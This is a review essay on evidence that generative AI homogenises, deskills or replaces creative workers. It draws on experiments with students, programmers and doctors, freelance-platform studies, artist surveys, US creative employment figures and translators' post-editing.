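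Designers can converge in a similar way. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, in which people sketched designs with the image generator Midjourney, with Google Image Search or with no aid. The Midjourney users produced less varied and less original designs than the others, and often imitated parts of the generated pictures. The researchers saw this as design fixation, in which people unconsciously stick to an example they have seen instead of exploring alternatives.

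Neither result shows that anyone lost a skill, since the similarity may come only from what people were given. Doshi and Hauser did not later ask participants to write a story without AI ideas, so the stories they collected don't show whether participants' ability rose, fell or stayed the same.

The amount of convergence also depends on what people are trying to do. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had people write with or without an AI assistant and rewarded them for either originality or technical quality. Those with AI had to use it at least once but could ignore its output. Riva and colleagues report that writers rewarded for originality copied fewer of the AI's suggestions word for word and produced more varied texts, although still less varied than those of people writing alone. A bonus can't restore an ability that a writer has lost,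 so at least some of the sameness in assisted work must come from how people choose to use the tool.

This sameness may also come from the models. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier studies examined particular models at one point in time, so it has been unclear whether the models' sameness is a temporary flaw or a permanent feature of such systems. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), AI help can also make people's styles more alike, along with forms of expression that used to differ between cultures.

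Homogenisation would be closer to deskilling if it lasted after people stopped using AI, and the evidence on that is mixed. Liu and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the students' answers were, with 1 meaning identical. On day 30, when everyone listed uses for a sponge unaided, similarity averaged 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the strategies group kept producing more similar ideas after the help ended, but the ideas group did not. Direct ideas had a lasting effect only in the first study, perhaps because its students had used ChatGPT for five days, while Kumar's participants had seen its ideas for only about six minutes.

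Even if people's ideas stay similar after they stop using AI, that doesn't mean each person has become less creative. Liu's raters scored each answer separately and rated the former ChatGPT users' answers at least as novel as other participants'. If thirty people all propose turning a sponge into a tiny mattress, each has had a fairly good idea, but anyone who wanted thirty different ideas, such as a publisher collecting cover proposals, loses out.

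### Fading skills, missed learning and lost tasks

Skill atrophy has the least direct evidence in creative work. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to what AI adds and too little to what its continued use may take away. They propose ways to measure "creative atrophy", but their paper is conceptual and reports no test of it. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, searched specifically for evidence of harm, with searches up to August 2025. Of the 584 empirical papers they collected, 21 were about AI, and most of those relied on self-reports.

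Many artists may not be at risk of losing their skills by relying on AI, because they don't use it. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, and 85% said they never used generative AI in their work. The respondents were unpaid volunteers and 99% of them disliked the technology, so the share among all visual artists is probably lower. The skills of artists who don't use AI could still decline for other reasons, such as getting fewer commissions.

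Many professionals are more worried about learners. Writers who helped develop the storytelling assistant described in *Fabula* (2026) feared that people who had a tool write for them would never learn the craft. One said that with some writing skills "you only get better by doing it". Another was glad not to have had such tools as a child, because they would have relied on them too much. These opinions come from the writers' own experience of learning to write, and they are consistent with experiments on students learning mathematics and programming. But the *Fabula* study didn't measure what beginners failed to learn.

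Neither Kumar's nor Liu's experiment taught anyone to write a scene or draw a figure, so there is little experimental evidence about creative learners. Over a few minutes, Kumar's coached groups did worse than people who had practised alone. Liu's students who had used ChatGPT did about as well without it as those who had never used it.

The part of the work a student hands over to AI also matters. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) reports on students at the Politecnico di Milano, who mostly used AI for research, writing and brainstorming. Generating prototypes, the trial versions of a design, was the only use linked to a change in students' sense of their own creativity or ownership, so even brainstorming with AI showed no such link. The study suggests that students may not count research as creative work. If so, they might not notice or mind getting less practice at it,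 although a designer who can't find out what users need will design the wrong thing, even if they design it well.

Whether workers lose skilled tasks to AI depends on what clients and employers ask for, so laboratory tests of creativity provide little evidence about it. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers are moving from making things to checking what AI has made. It describes a potentially self-reinforcing process in which the market value of freelancers' skills falls, so they learn whatever will keep them in work this month, have less time to learn anything deeply, and become more dependent on AI. They use AI to teach themselves new skills, but they don't trust it as their main teacher because it is inconsistent, misses context and needs checking. The argument is plausible for illustrators who sell one cover at a time and have no employer to pay for training.

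## Evidence of skill loss in medicine, programming and study

Skills in medicine, programming and study are easier to measure than creativity, because a doctor finds a growth or misses it, a program runs or crashes, and an exam has a marking scheme. Some doctors and students have also used AI for months or years, whereas most creativity experiments lasted minutes or days. Research in these fields therefore gives firmer evidence about deskilling, though applying it to illustrators and novelists takes some care.

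### Doctors who had got used to AI

The best-known evidence of possible skill atrophy comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how often doctors found such growths when they worked without AI. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the hospitals introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors had used the AI for just three months, according to The Week's *‘Deskilling’*. Unlike a chatbot or an image generator, the tool detected growths and did not generate anything.

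If lost skill explains the whole drop, doctors failed to find a growth in about six more examinations out of every hundred. But the study was observational and only compared results before and after AI was introduced, so, as Trattner points out, it can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in those months. If the detection rate had also fallen by 4 points among doctors who never had AI, perhaps because patients were younger, the effect of AI would be a loss of only 2 points. The doctors may also have still recognised growths as well as ever but searched less carefully because they were used to a tool that pointed growths out. Testing them on recorded examinations would help distinguish these explanations.

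Research on aviation lends the result some support. Trattner cites Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that pilots in automated cockpits get worse at flying skills they seldom practise, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures. However, Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with a series of decisions and detected no decline in skill afterwards.

### Programmers learning something new

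In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI can keep people from acquiring a skill. Their 52 participants all programmed regularly in Python, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

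The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper states this gap of 17 percentage points but also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. Either gap is large (p = 0.010). The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores differed most on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

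Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took its code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
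| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI and were no slower. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took longest and learned least, so extra time on a task doesn't help much if the assistant solves the problems. These comparisons are weaker than the main result because participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who pick up new ideas quickly may be more inclined to ask about concepts. The groups were also small, and the best score in the table comes from two people.

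Participants were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the results can't show how much either group would have known a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require less from the user, because working out what to ask seemed to help people understand the problem. Their pilot studies also showed that unassisted tests can be hard to enforce. In one, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter instructions.

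Evidence from real practice is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 paper on how elite skills form, found that newer learners practise differently from earlier cohorts, in a way consistent with AI use. It rules out the possibility that established users had simply taken up AI, but does not show that AI caused the difference between cohorts.

### Giving up sooner

People who get used to quick answers may also stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 30-day ChatGPT study, tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could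 get the answer by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and they lost no money for skipping or answering incorrectly.

| Last three problems, without AI | Solved: AI group | Solved: others | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
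| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly misleading. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying. The check and an attention test removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The repeat experiment instead used a pretest taken without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.239). The evidence that AI makes people give up therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment and the flawed first one.

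In the repeated experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems without AI, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Coaching was associated with worse results in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, but Liu's participants could ask for hints when they wanted. Participants also chose how to use the AI, which affects the comparison. The few who had the AI but said they ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it, although both groups had worked unaided.

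As in Kumar's experiments, the lower scores probably come from missed practice rather than forgetting, though less willingness to try may also play a part. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing the AI. In the later experiments, the groups without AI lost a sidebar too, but it contained only general tips or solutions they had already seen, which are easier to do without. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

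### Learning over months and years

AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) randomly assigned 153 students learning mathematical proofs to get access to an AI support system earlier or later in their course. Earlier access raised homework scores by 2.56 points, but the two groups scored about the same on an exam without AI (70.0 and 71.5). Other results are mixed. Bastani and colleagues found that practising with GPT-4 lowered high-school students' later maths scores unless the system worked as a tutor. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI gained 7.2 percentage points on a test and were still ahead a week later.

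*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period than any of these experiments. It uses 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary students in one county in central China, including monthly closed-book exams, homework scores and the time each assignment took. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's scores with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

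After adoption, homework scores rose by 18% and the time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. Exam scores declined gradually, and six to ten months after adoption they were 20% lower than the comparison predicts. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, entrance exam scores fell by 24% for high school and 18% for college. Across all adopters, they fell by about 7%. One reason for the smaller average fall is that entrance exams cover several years of material, much of which later adopters had learned before they used AI. Few students used AI in 2023, so the two-year estimates must depend on a small minority.

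The losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who seem to have had AI do their homework. They finished faster than the fastest students without AI and got about the marks the AI would be expected to get. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little. The pattern was similar among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, though in both studies the participants chose their own way of working.

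The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and some may have turned to it because they had lost interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that adopters' scores moved in parallel with other students' scores until they started using AI. Collapses of this size were also very rare in 2022 and 2023, when most students had not yet started using it. These are good answers, but the effect is still surprisingly large, at 1.4 standard deviations. Averaging over many subjects inflates that figure by making scores vary less, and the effect is about half as big by the more usual measure. Even that is more than twice the gain in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, which its authors considered large for education. The adoption dates also come from students' memories, although teachers had told them to look up their account registration dates.

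The harm may be shrinking. Among students who had used AI for five months, exam scores fell by around 25% in early 2023 and around 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers had adapted. The fall varied by subject, from 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography to 9% in Chinese. The students were learning new material, so the study, like the programming experiment, concerns people failing to acquire skills rather than losing skills they already had.

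### What jobs require

*Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026), a discussion paper from the IZA network of labour economists, examines the removal of skilled tasks from jobs. It uses O*NET, an American database that describes each occupation by about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge. Surveyed workers rate how important each one is to their job and what level the job requires. Cantarella and colleagues multiplied the two ratings and compared the results for 2011 and 2025.

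Cantarella and colleagues measured exposure to AI in two ways. One matched each human capability to AI benchmarks with similar descriptions and used the models' scores. The other counted AI research and news about the capability. Within an occupation, requirements rose more, or fell less, for the capabilities most exposed to AI. But the occupations most exposed overall had larger falls in their total requirements. An exposure score 0.25 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall in total requirements of about 3.5 percentage points by the benchmark measure and 6.5 by the publication measure. They conclude that jobs are becoming more specialised and need a narrower range of abilities.

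The total could also fall because a job needs the same range of capabilities at a lower level, which would be closer to what Braverman described. The benchmark scores begin in 2023, but the changes in jobs go back to 2011, so some of the narrowing probably happened before generative AI was widely used. The result for individual capabilities weakened when the researchers looked at levels alone, and it disappeared when they used the publication measure.

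The publication measure gives odd results for creative work. It places originality among the capabilities most exposed to AI and knowledge of fine arts among the least. An illustrator needs both, so her job's overall score wouldn't reveal much about how an image generator affects her work. And since O*NET describes jobs, not individual workers, it can't show whether anyone has become less skilled.

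### From debugging to drawing

The results on learning probably apply to the more routine parts of creative work, such as drawing a hand, colouring a night scene or drafting a clear paragraph. People learn these things by practising and correcting their mistakes, many of which are recognisable, like a shadow that falls towards the lamp. An illustrator's assistant who has a tool finish every sketch is in much the same position as the programmers who let AI write their code. Those programmers fell furthest behind in debugging, so if the comparison holds, he will have most trouble working out why a picture looks wrong. He might learn much more by painting the shadow himself and asking the tool what is wrong with it.

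Some evidence also comes from everyday writing. Shen and Tamkin describe experiments by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. This shows only that people gained no lasting skill, not that they lost any. Strömberg and colleagues cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT struggled to recall their own arguments.

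The case is weaker for established artists because it rests on the colonoscopy study and on comparisons with work such as flying. The research on pilots suggests that an illustrator who stopped finishing her own pictures might keep a steady hand for longer than she remembered how to plan a difficult scene. Many artists also enjoy drawing and do it in their spare time, which gives them a protection that most students lack. But an illustrator on a deadline has a better excuse than a student for letting the machine do the work, because the publisher wants a finished cover, while homework is meant as practice.

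Taste, voice and choice of subject are much harder to study because there is no agreed test for them. A laboratory can check whether a doctor has removed a dangerous growth, but not whether a novelist was right to tell a lighthouse keeper's story through his daughter. If the novelist's style changed after two years with AI, some readers would call it a decline and others a development. Researchers could ask whether readers still recognise her unaided pages as hers, but that would measure how distinctive her voice is, not how good. None of these studies tested whether people need to draw or write to develop taste, in which case AI use may weaken it indirectly. An art director, for example, may have needed to draw before she could judge other people's drawings.

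## Job replacement in creative work: what it is and how much has occurred

Claims that AI is taking creative jobs can refer to any of four outcomes: AI takes over a task that a person used to do, an artist loses a commission, an artist's pay or hours fall, or a whole occupation shrinks. People often cite evidence of a smaller loss, such as a cancelled commission, as if it proved a larger one, such as a shrinking occupation.

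### How each loss can happen without the next

Suppose the illustrator of the lighthouse cover draws 24 covers a year for £1,000 each, and then starts using an AI tool for the colouring. AI now does one of her tasks, but she has as many commissions as before. If her publishers keep paying £1,000 per cover, she earns the same for fewer hours of work.

An illustrator loses a commission when a publisher generates a cover it would otherwise have paid her to draw. Her income may not change, though, if she usually turns down a few jobs a year for lack of time, because she can accept one of those instead.

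An illustrator's pay falls when she can't replace lost work, or when publishers offer less for the work that remains. If she illustrated 20 covers at £900 each, she would earn £18,000, down a quarter from £24,000. If she and her colleagues all accept lower pay and stay, the number of illustrators doesn't change. The occupation shrinks only when more people leave than join, as when she retrains as a teacher and nobody takes her place.

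An illustrator's pay can fall merely because a publisher could generate a cover instead of hiring her. This isn't strictly job replacement, because she still has the work, but it may hurt her just as much. Some generated pictures also don't replace anyone. If a self-published novelist generates a cover but would otherwise have used a free photograph, no illustrator loses work.

### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

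Some of the clearest evidence comes from freelance platforms, where clients advertise jobs online and freelancers bid for them. The platforms record every advert and contract, so after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, economists could look for its effects within months. *From Producing to Validating* cites two studies of this kind, and both found that the work most exposed to AI suffered.

*Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counts job adverts on a large platform. Its comparison group is work that Demirci and colleagues considered harder to automate, such as video and audio services. In an invented example, adverts for logos fall from 1,000 to 750 while adverts for video editing fall from 1,000 to 900. The expected number of logo adverts without AI is then 900, and the actual number is 150 lower, a relative fall of 17%.

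Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, adverts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to the comparison group. Adverts for image creation fell by 17% after the release of image generators. Since each advert is for a separate job, this is evidence of lost commissions. The remaining writing and coding adverts were for more complex, better-paid work, so clients had probably stopped advertising the simplest jobs first. But more freelancers were competing for each job, and many may have earned less even though average advertised pay had risen.

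Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The short-term effects of generative artificial intelligence on employment*, compared the contracts and earnings of freelancers in more and less exposed occupations before and after the tools came out. Freelancers in exposed occupations lost about 2% of their contracts and 5% of their monthly earnings. These falls are much smaller than the fall in job adverts. Many adverts never lead to a hire, so nobody loses a contract when they disappear, and a freelancer who loses one kind of job can sometimes take another.

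Experienced, top-rated freelancers in this study did no better than the rest, and there were signs that they did worse. This would be expected if AI levels performance in the way Crowston and Bolici describe, because clients would then have less reason to prefer a freelancer with hundreds of good reviews.

Both studies assume that exposed and less exposed work would have followed the same trend without AI. This may not hold, because technology companies cut back in late 2022 and may have bought less code and website copy even without AI. Displaced freelancers may also move into less exposed occupations and push down earnings there, which would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

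The data are also old, covering only the first months of tools that have since improved greatly. AI now produces video and speech too, so Demirci and colleagues' comparison group would no longer be suitable. The effect today could be much larger. It could also be smaller outside these platforms, on which clients mostly buy short jobs from strangers. A publisher who has worked with the same illustrator for ten years, for example, might be slower to drop her.

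### Illustrators who compete with AI pictures

In a more recent study, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) examined Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their work, much of it showing characters from games and comics. AI pictures flooded some subjects, which could include a popular series such as Pokémon, more than others. Illustrators who drew the most affected subjects reduced their uploads more than other illustrators did.

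Those with greater exposure also began to avoid tags common on AI pictures and to draw characters from a wider range of series. Kim and colleagues interpret this as spreading risk. An illustrator who had drawn only Pokémon might now draw characters from five series, so a surge in AI pictures of one series would hurt her less.

Someone who uploads half as many pictures hasn't necessarily lost any paid work, since many people post on such sites for pleasure or to attract attention. Artists may also take work offline because they don't want AI companies to train on it. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that the Association of Photographers, a professional body based in Britain, gave this as the most likely reason why its members now show 46% fewer pictures on their websites. The same concern could explain a general fall in uploads to Pixiv, but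 it explains less well why illustrators changed their subjects, since drawing a different character doesn't stop a company from copying the picture.

### What illustrators and photographers report

In 2026, 46% of 549 illustrators surveyed by the Association of Illustrators, which represents illustrators in the United Kingdom, said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI. The figure was 32% in 2025, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's report on the findings, *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026).

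These percentages are shares of people, not of commissions, so an illustrator who has lost one job to AI counts as much as one who has lost twenty. If 100 illustrators each drew 24 covers a year and 46 of them lost one cover each, the group would have lost about 2% of its work. Many illustrators lost more than the equivalent of one cover. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could put a figure on it, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past year (two or three covers, if each pays £1,000), four in ten at least £5,000 and nearly a quarter at least £10,000.

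The rise from 32% to 46% is hard to interpret because different people may have answered in the two years. Also, as long as the same people stay in the profession, the share who have ever lost a job to AI cannot fall, and it can rise even if no more work is lost to AI this year than last. An earlier survey, by the Society of Authors in 2024, found that 26% of illustrators had lost work, but it covered a different group (European Writers' Council, *SoA Survey UK*, 2024).

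More than half of the association's respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the past year, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. Clients had pressed 31% to accept lower fees and asked 27% to deliver faster. The association warned against blaming AI for all of this, because the economy was weak and clients had been squeezing creative budgets for years.

Clients had handed some tasks to AI. According to 新京报, 62% of the illustrators had received AI-generated images in a brief or a mood board, a collection of pictures that shows an artist what the client wants. Clients had asked 36% of the illustrators to trace, alter or redraw an AI image. This is paid work, but it differs from drawing a cover from scratch.

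Of the illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work, compared with 36% of the others. The association's figures don't explain the gap, but these illustrators may have fewer long-standing clients or do more of the work that generators handle well. The overall figure of 46% implies that about 42% of respondents put themselves in a marginalised group. If the share in the profession is lower, 46% is probably too high an estimate for illustrators as a whole.

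Photographers' income can rise even as their commissions fall. About 600 members of the Association of Photographers, a fifth of the membership, answered its 2026 survey, and 58% said they had lost work to generative AI. PetaPixel reports that respondents' commissions were falling, yet their income had risen by 10% in a year. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that the 58% was unchanged from 2025, but the average reported loss grew from about £14,400 to £34,900.

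The average loss more than doubled in a year when income rose, which is odd. Average income may have risen because the busiest photographers raised their prices, even as others lost clients. Some people may also have measured their losses against what they had hoped to earn. Illustrators' earnings were uneven too, even before the latest survey. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reported that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but shrinking for some others, and that more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field.

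Generative AI can reduce novelists' income even when publishers don't use it to replace their novels. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 39% of British novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example because they had lost the other work that pays for their writing time. A novelist who also writes advertising copy may lose that work but keep her book contract. The report's most quoted result, that 51% think AI is likely to replace their fiction entirely, measures what novelists expect rather than work they have already lost.

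### Fewer opportunities, higher earnings

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* reports that 90% of respondents said generative AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54% said it had reduced their income, and 43% were neutral. Many therefore felt that work was getting scarcer although their income hadn't fallen, or hadn't fallen yet. One respondent had been fired, while an illustrator and printmaker said the spread of AI pictures had "just brought me more customers" who wanted things made by hand. Surveys of other artists can give almost opposite results.

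*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty et al., 2026) reports a survey in which 66% of creative workers said they earned more by using AI. All 50 respondents came from Contra, a freelancer network run by the company that employs the researchers. Only one respondent did not use AI at all, but 27 said it supported only 1% to 25% of their creative process. Half expected AI to replace some creative tasks, although most were optimistic about its effect on creativity.

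Even if Contra had picked the 50 at random from a much larger group, the true share earning more could easily be anywhere from 52% to 78%. The survey also covered only people who still belonged to a freelance network, so it would probably have missed a designer who had given up freelancing because her clients now generate their own logos.

May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports a much larger survey by Envato, which sells templates, stock images and AI tools to designers. Of 1,033 creative workers, 58% used AI every day, but only a quarter had gained financially. More than half did not tell their clients that they used AI. They may have good reason not to, because research by Jin Kim and others, cited in *From Producing to Validating*, found that people pay less for work done with AI even when it is equally good.

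| Who answered | Who asked them | What they reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 549 illustrators | Their trade association | 46% had lost work to AI |
| About 600 photographers | Their professional body | 58% had lost work to AI, while income rose by 10% |
| 378 visual artists | Researchers, mostly through social media | 90% had fewer opportunities to earn, 54% had lower income |
| 50 freelancers | Contra, their freelance network | 66% earned more by using AI |
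| 1,033 creative workers | Envato, a seller of creative tools | About 25% had gained financially |

Recruitment explains much of the disagreement. The Association of Illustrators began the invitation to its *AI and the Future of Illustration* survey by describing reduced fees, imitation of artists' styles and unauthorised use of their work. It told illustrators that their answers would support campaigning and talks with the government. The association also invited responses from people whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to complete the ten-minute survey.

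A modest difference in response rates can change a survey's result a lot. If 30% of all illustrators had lost work to AI and were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 46% of respondents. The same imbalance in the other direction would turn a true figure of 49% into Contra's 66%. Nobody knows how large the imbalance was in either survey.

The researchers who surveyed the 378 visual artists did more to check who was answering. They recruited some by handing out flyers at a convention and asking artists they trusted to pass on the survey. They found the other 343 through social media, where they asked for a portfolio or other proof of profession. These checks keep out impostors but don't make the sample representative. The researchers acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects on the workplace may attract people with strong and negative views. The lead researcher is also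 a professional illustrator whose own network spread the invitation.

Surveys can miss losses as well as exaggerate them. A client who decides to generate a cover with AI rarely tells the illustrator he would have hired, so she may notice only that she has less work than usual. A freelancer who earns more with AI may also be taking jobs from someone slower, and neither of them would know. The platform studies are therefore better evidence of how much work has been lost, while the surveys are better evidence of what happened to the people who lost it.

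### American creative employment

Politano (2026) reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that creative industries in the United States lost more than 200,000 jobs in the four years to September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Media employment had previously fallen this sharply for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000.

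Politano considers it extremely difficult to prove how many of these job losses AI caused. Media companies avoid discussing their use of AI, because audiences might object and because it could weaken their copyright. He thinks the best evidence is that every part of the digital arts industry is losing jobs while in-person entertainment, which AI can't perform, keeps growing.

This comparison is weakened because the other likely causes also affect live performance less. Social media competes with television for viewers, but less directly, if at all, with concerts. A studio can produce a series abroad, but a Chicago theatre has to perform near its audience. Live entertainment was also still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, so some growth was likely anyway. The pattern is consistent with AI replacing people, but it would look much the same if AI had played a small part.

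In film and television, there are strong explanations for the job losses other than AI. Studios have merged, which leaves them with duplicate departments, such as marketing, that they don't need. Streaming services ordered a record number of series around 2022 and then cut back, so the four years start from an unusual peak. Strikes by writers and actors in 2023 stopped most American productions for months. Employment was already falling fast when AI video was far too crude to replace a film crew.

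The effect of social media on jobs is harder to separate from that of AI. Politano notes that films and television are losing viewing time to videos by ordinary users, and that people increasingly make such videos with AI. A studio could therefore lose jobs because of AI without using it. But viewers had been moving to social media for years before generative AI, so AI can have caused only part of that shift.

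In publishing, the decline goes back even further. Newspapers and magazines were cutting staff for decades before ChatGPT, and a continuation of that trend would account for some of the 70,000. The downturns in broadcasting, streaming and graphic design are more unusual, since employment there had been fairly stable. AI may also explain more of the recent losses than of the earlier ones, because the tools have improved and the losses have accelerated in recent months even though the strikes are long over.

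A breakdown by occupation would help decide between these explanations. When a production moves abroad, set carpenters lose their jobs along with concept artists, who draw the first designs of characters and places. If studios were replacing people with image generators, concept artists would lose their jobs first, while carpenters would keep theirs. Politano's totals are by industry, so they count both groups together with the studio's accountants and leave out artists who work in other industries, such as an illustrator at a car maker.

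Payroll employment figures of this kind also usually omit the self-employed, including most book cover illustrators. In a British survey by Queen Mary University of London, freelancers and others without standard contracts faced the highest risks from generative AI. If the same is true in the United States, payroll figures miss many of the people AI affects most.

Other labour market evidence is less gloomy. Adobe (2026) found that American job adverts for creative workers had risen over six months, though Adobe sells AI tools to the companies that employ these workers, and some adverts may only be to replace people who have left. The economist Makridis, who has studied artists' employment, thinks AI has so far mainly reorganised creative work. Artists go through more versions and produce more, and their hours may rise before their pay does. An illustrator whose client now expects ten sketches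 instead of three could keep all her commissions and her annual income while earning less per hour.

### How far the evidence reaches

Some tasks have almost certainly passed to AI, since clients now generate mood boards that someone used to assemble. The loss of commissions is also well supported, because the platform studies and the surveys both find it despite their different weaknesses. The size of that loss is unknown outside freelance platforms, and also on the platforms since 2023.

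The evidence on pay is mixed. Freelancers in occupations exposed to AI earned less soon after the tools appeared, and many illustrators report falling incomes. But photographers reported higher incomes while losing commissions, and some freelancers say AI has helped them earn more. It is plausible, but not established, that AI has reduced creative workers' pay overall.

The case that creative occupations are shrinking is the weakest of the four. American creative industries have lost jobs, but nobody has shown how many of those losses AI caused, or that there are fewer illustrators or novelists than there would have been without it. An occupation can take years to shrink, because experienced workers with financial commitments tend to accept lower fees before they leave. A drop in newcomers may be an earlier sign. One illustrator among the 378 visual artists had already seen many younger artists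 give up because they saw no future in art.

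## When creative work becomes the correction of machine drafts

Clients who no longer pay people to create work may still pay them to correct machine drafts. Many illustrators now get requests to redraw AI pictures, and some employees' whole jobs have changed in this way. SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) retells a Straits Times story about Ain Moses, a 25-year-old who took a job as an illustrator at a Malaysian publisher. Her work became typing prompts and tidying up the results, although her job title and contract stayed the same.

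Moses had stopped drawing at work, so she was getting less of the practice that maintains an illustrator's skill. An employer also has less reason to pay an illustrator's wage for tidying machine drafts. A job that changes like this can lead to both deskilling and job replacement, although Moses wouldn't have appeared in any count of lost jobs and nobody has shown that she draws less well than before. She resigned after her post about the change reached around seven million views and brought her new commissions, which few people in her position could count on.

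### What a post-editor does

Translators have the longest experience of this change. In 1966 the ALPAC report, an American assessment of machine translation, found the results inadequate even after people had corrected them, as Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*. Machine translation later improved, and post-editing moved from the fringe of the language industry to its centre, according to Nakul Rajpal's *From Producing to Validating*.

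Translators who work from scratch often read the whole text first to get a feel for its tone and technical terms. Seven of the 19 translators Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed said they did this. A post-editor receives the original and a machine draft, usually divided into sentences. For each sentence, she compares the two and then keeps the draft, changes it, or deletes it and translates the original herself. She also has to keep the terms consistent and check that the tone suits the readers.

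Fluent mistakes are the hardest to catch. Suppose a French novel about a lighthouse keeper has "Il alluma le feu", and the machine draft translates it as "He lit the fire". The English is good, but *feu* can also mean the light of a lighthouse, and here the keeper has lit his lamp. Any reader would stop at "He the fire lit", but only someone who goes back to the French and knows the nautical meaning will notice this error. The post-editor therefore has to be suspicious of every sentence, including the many that turn out to be right. "You can't turn your back to it," a legal translator told Chechelnitsky and colleagues, comparing the use of AI for a draft to boiling something on the stove.

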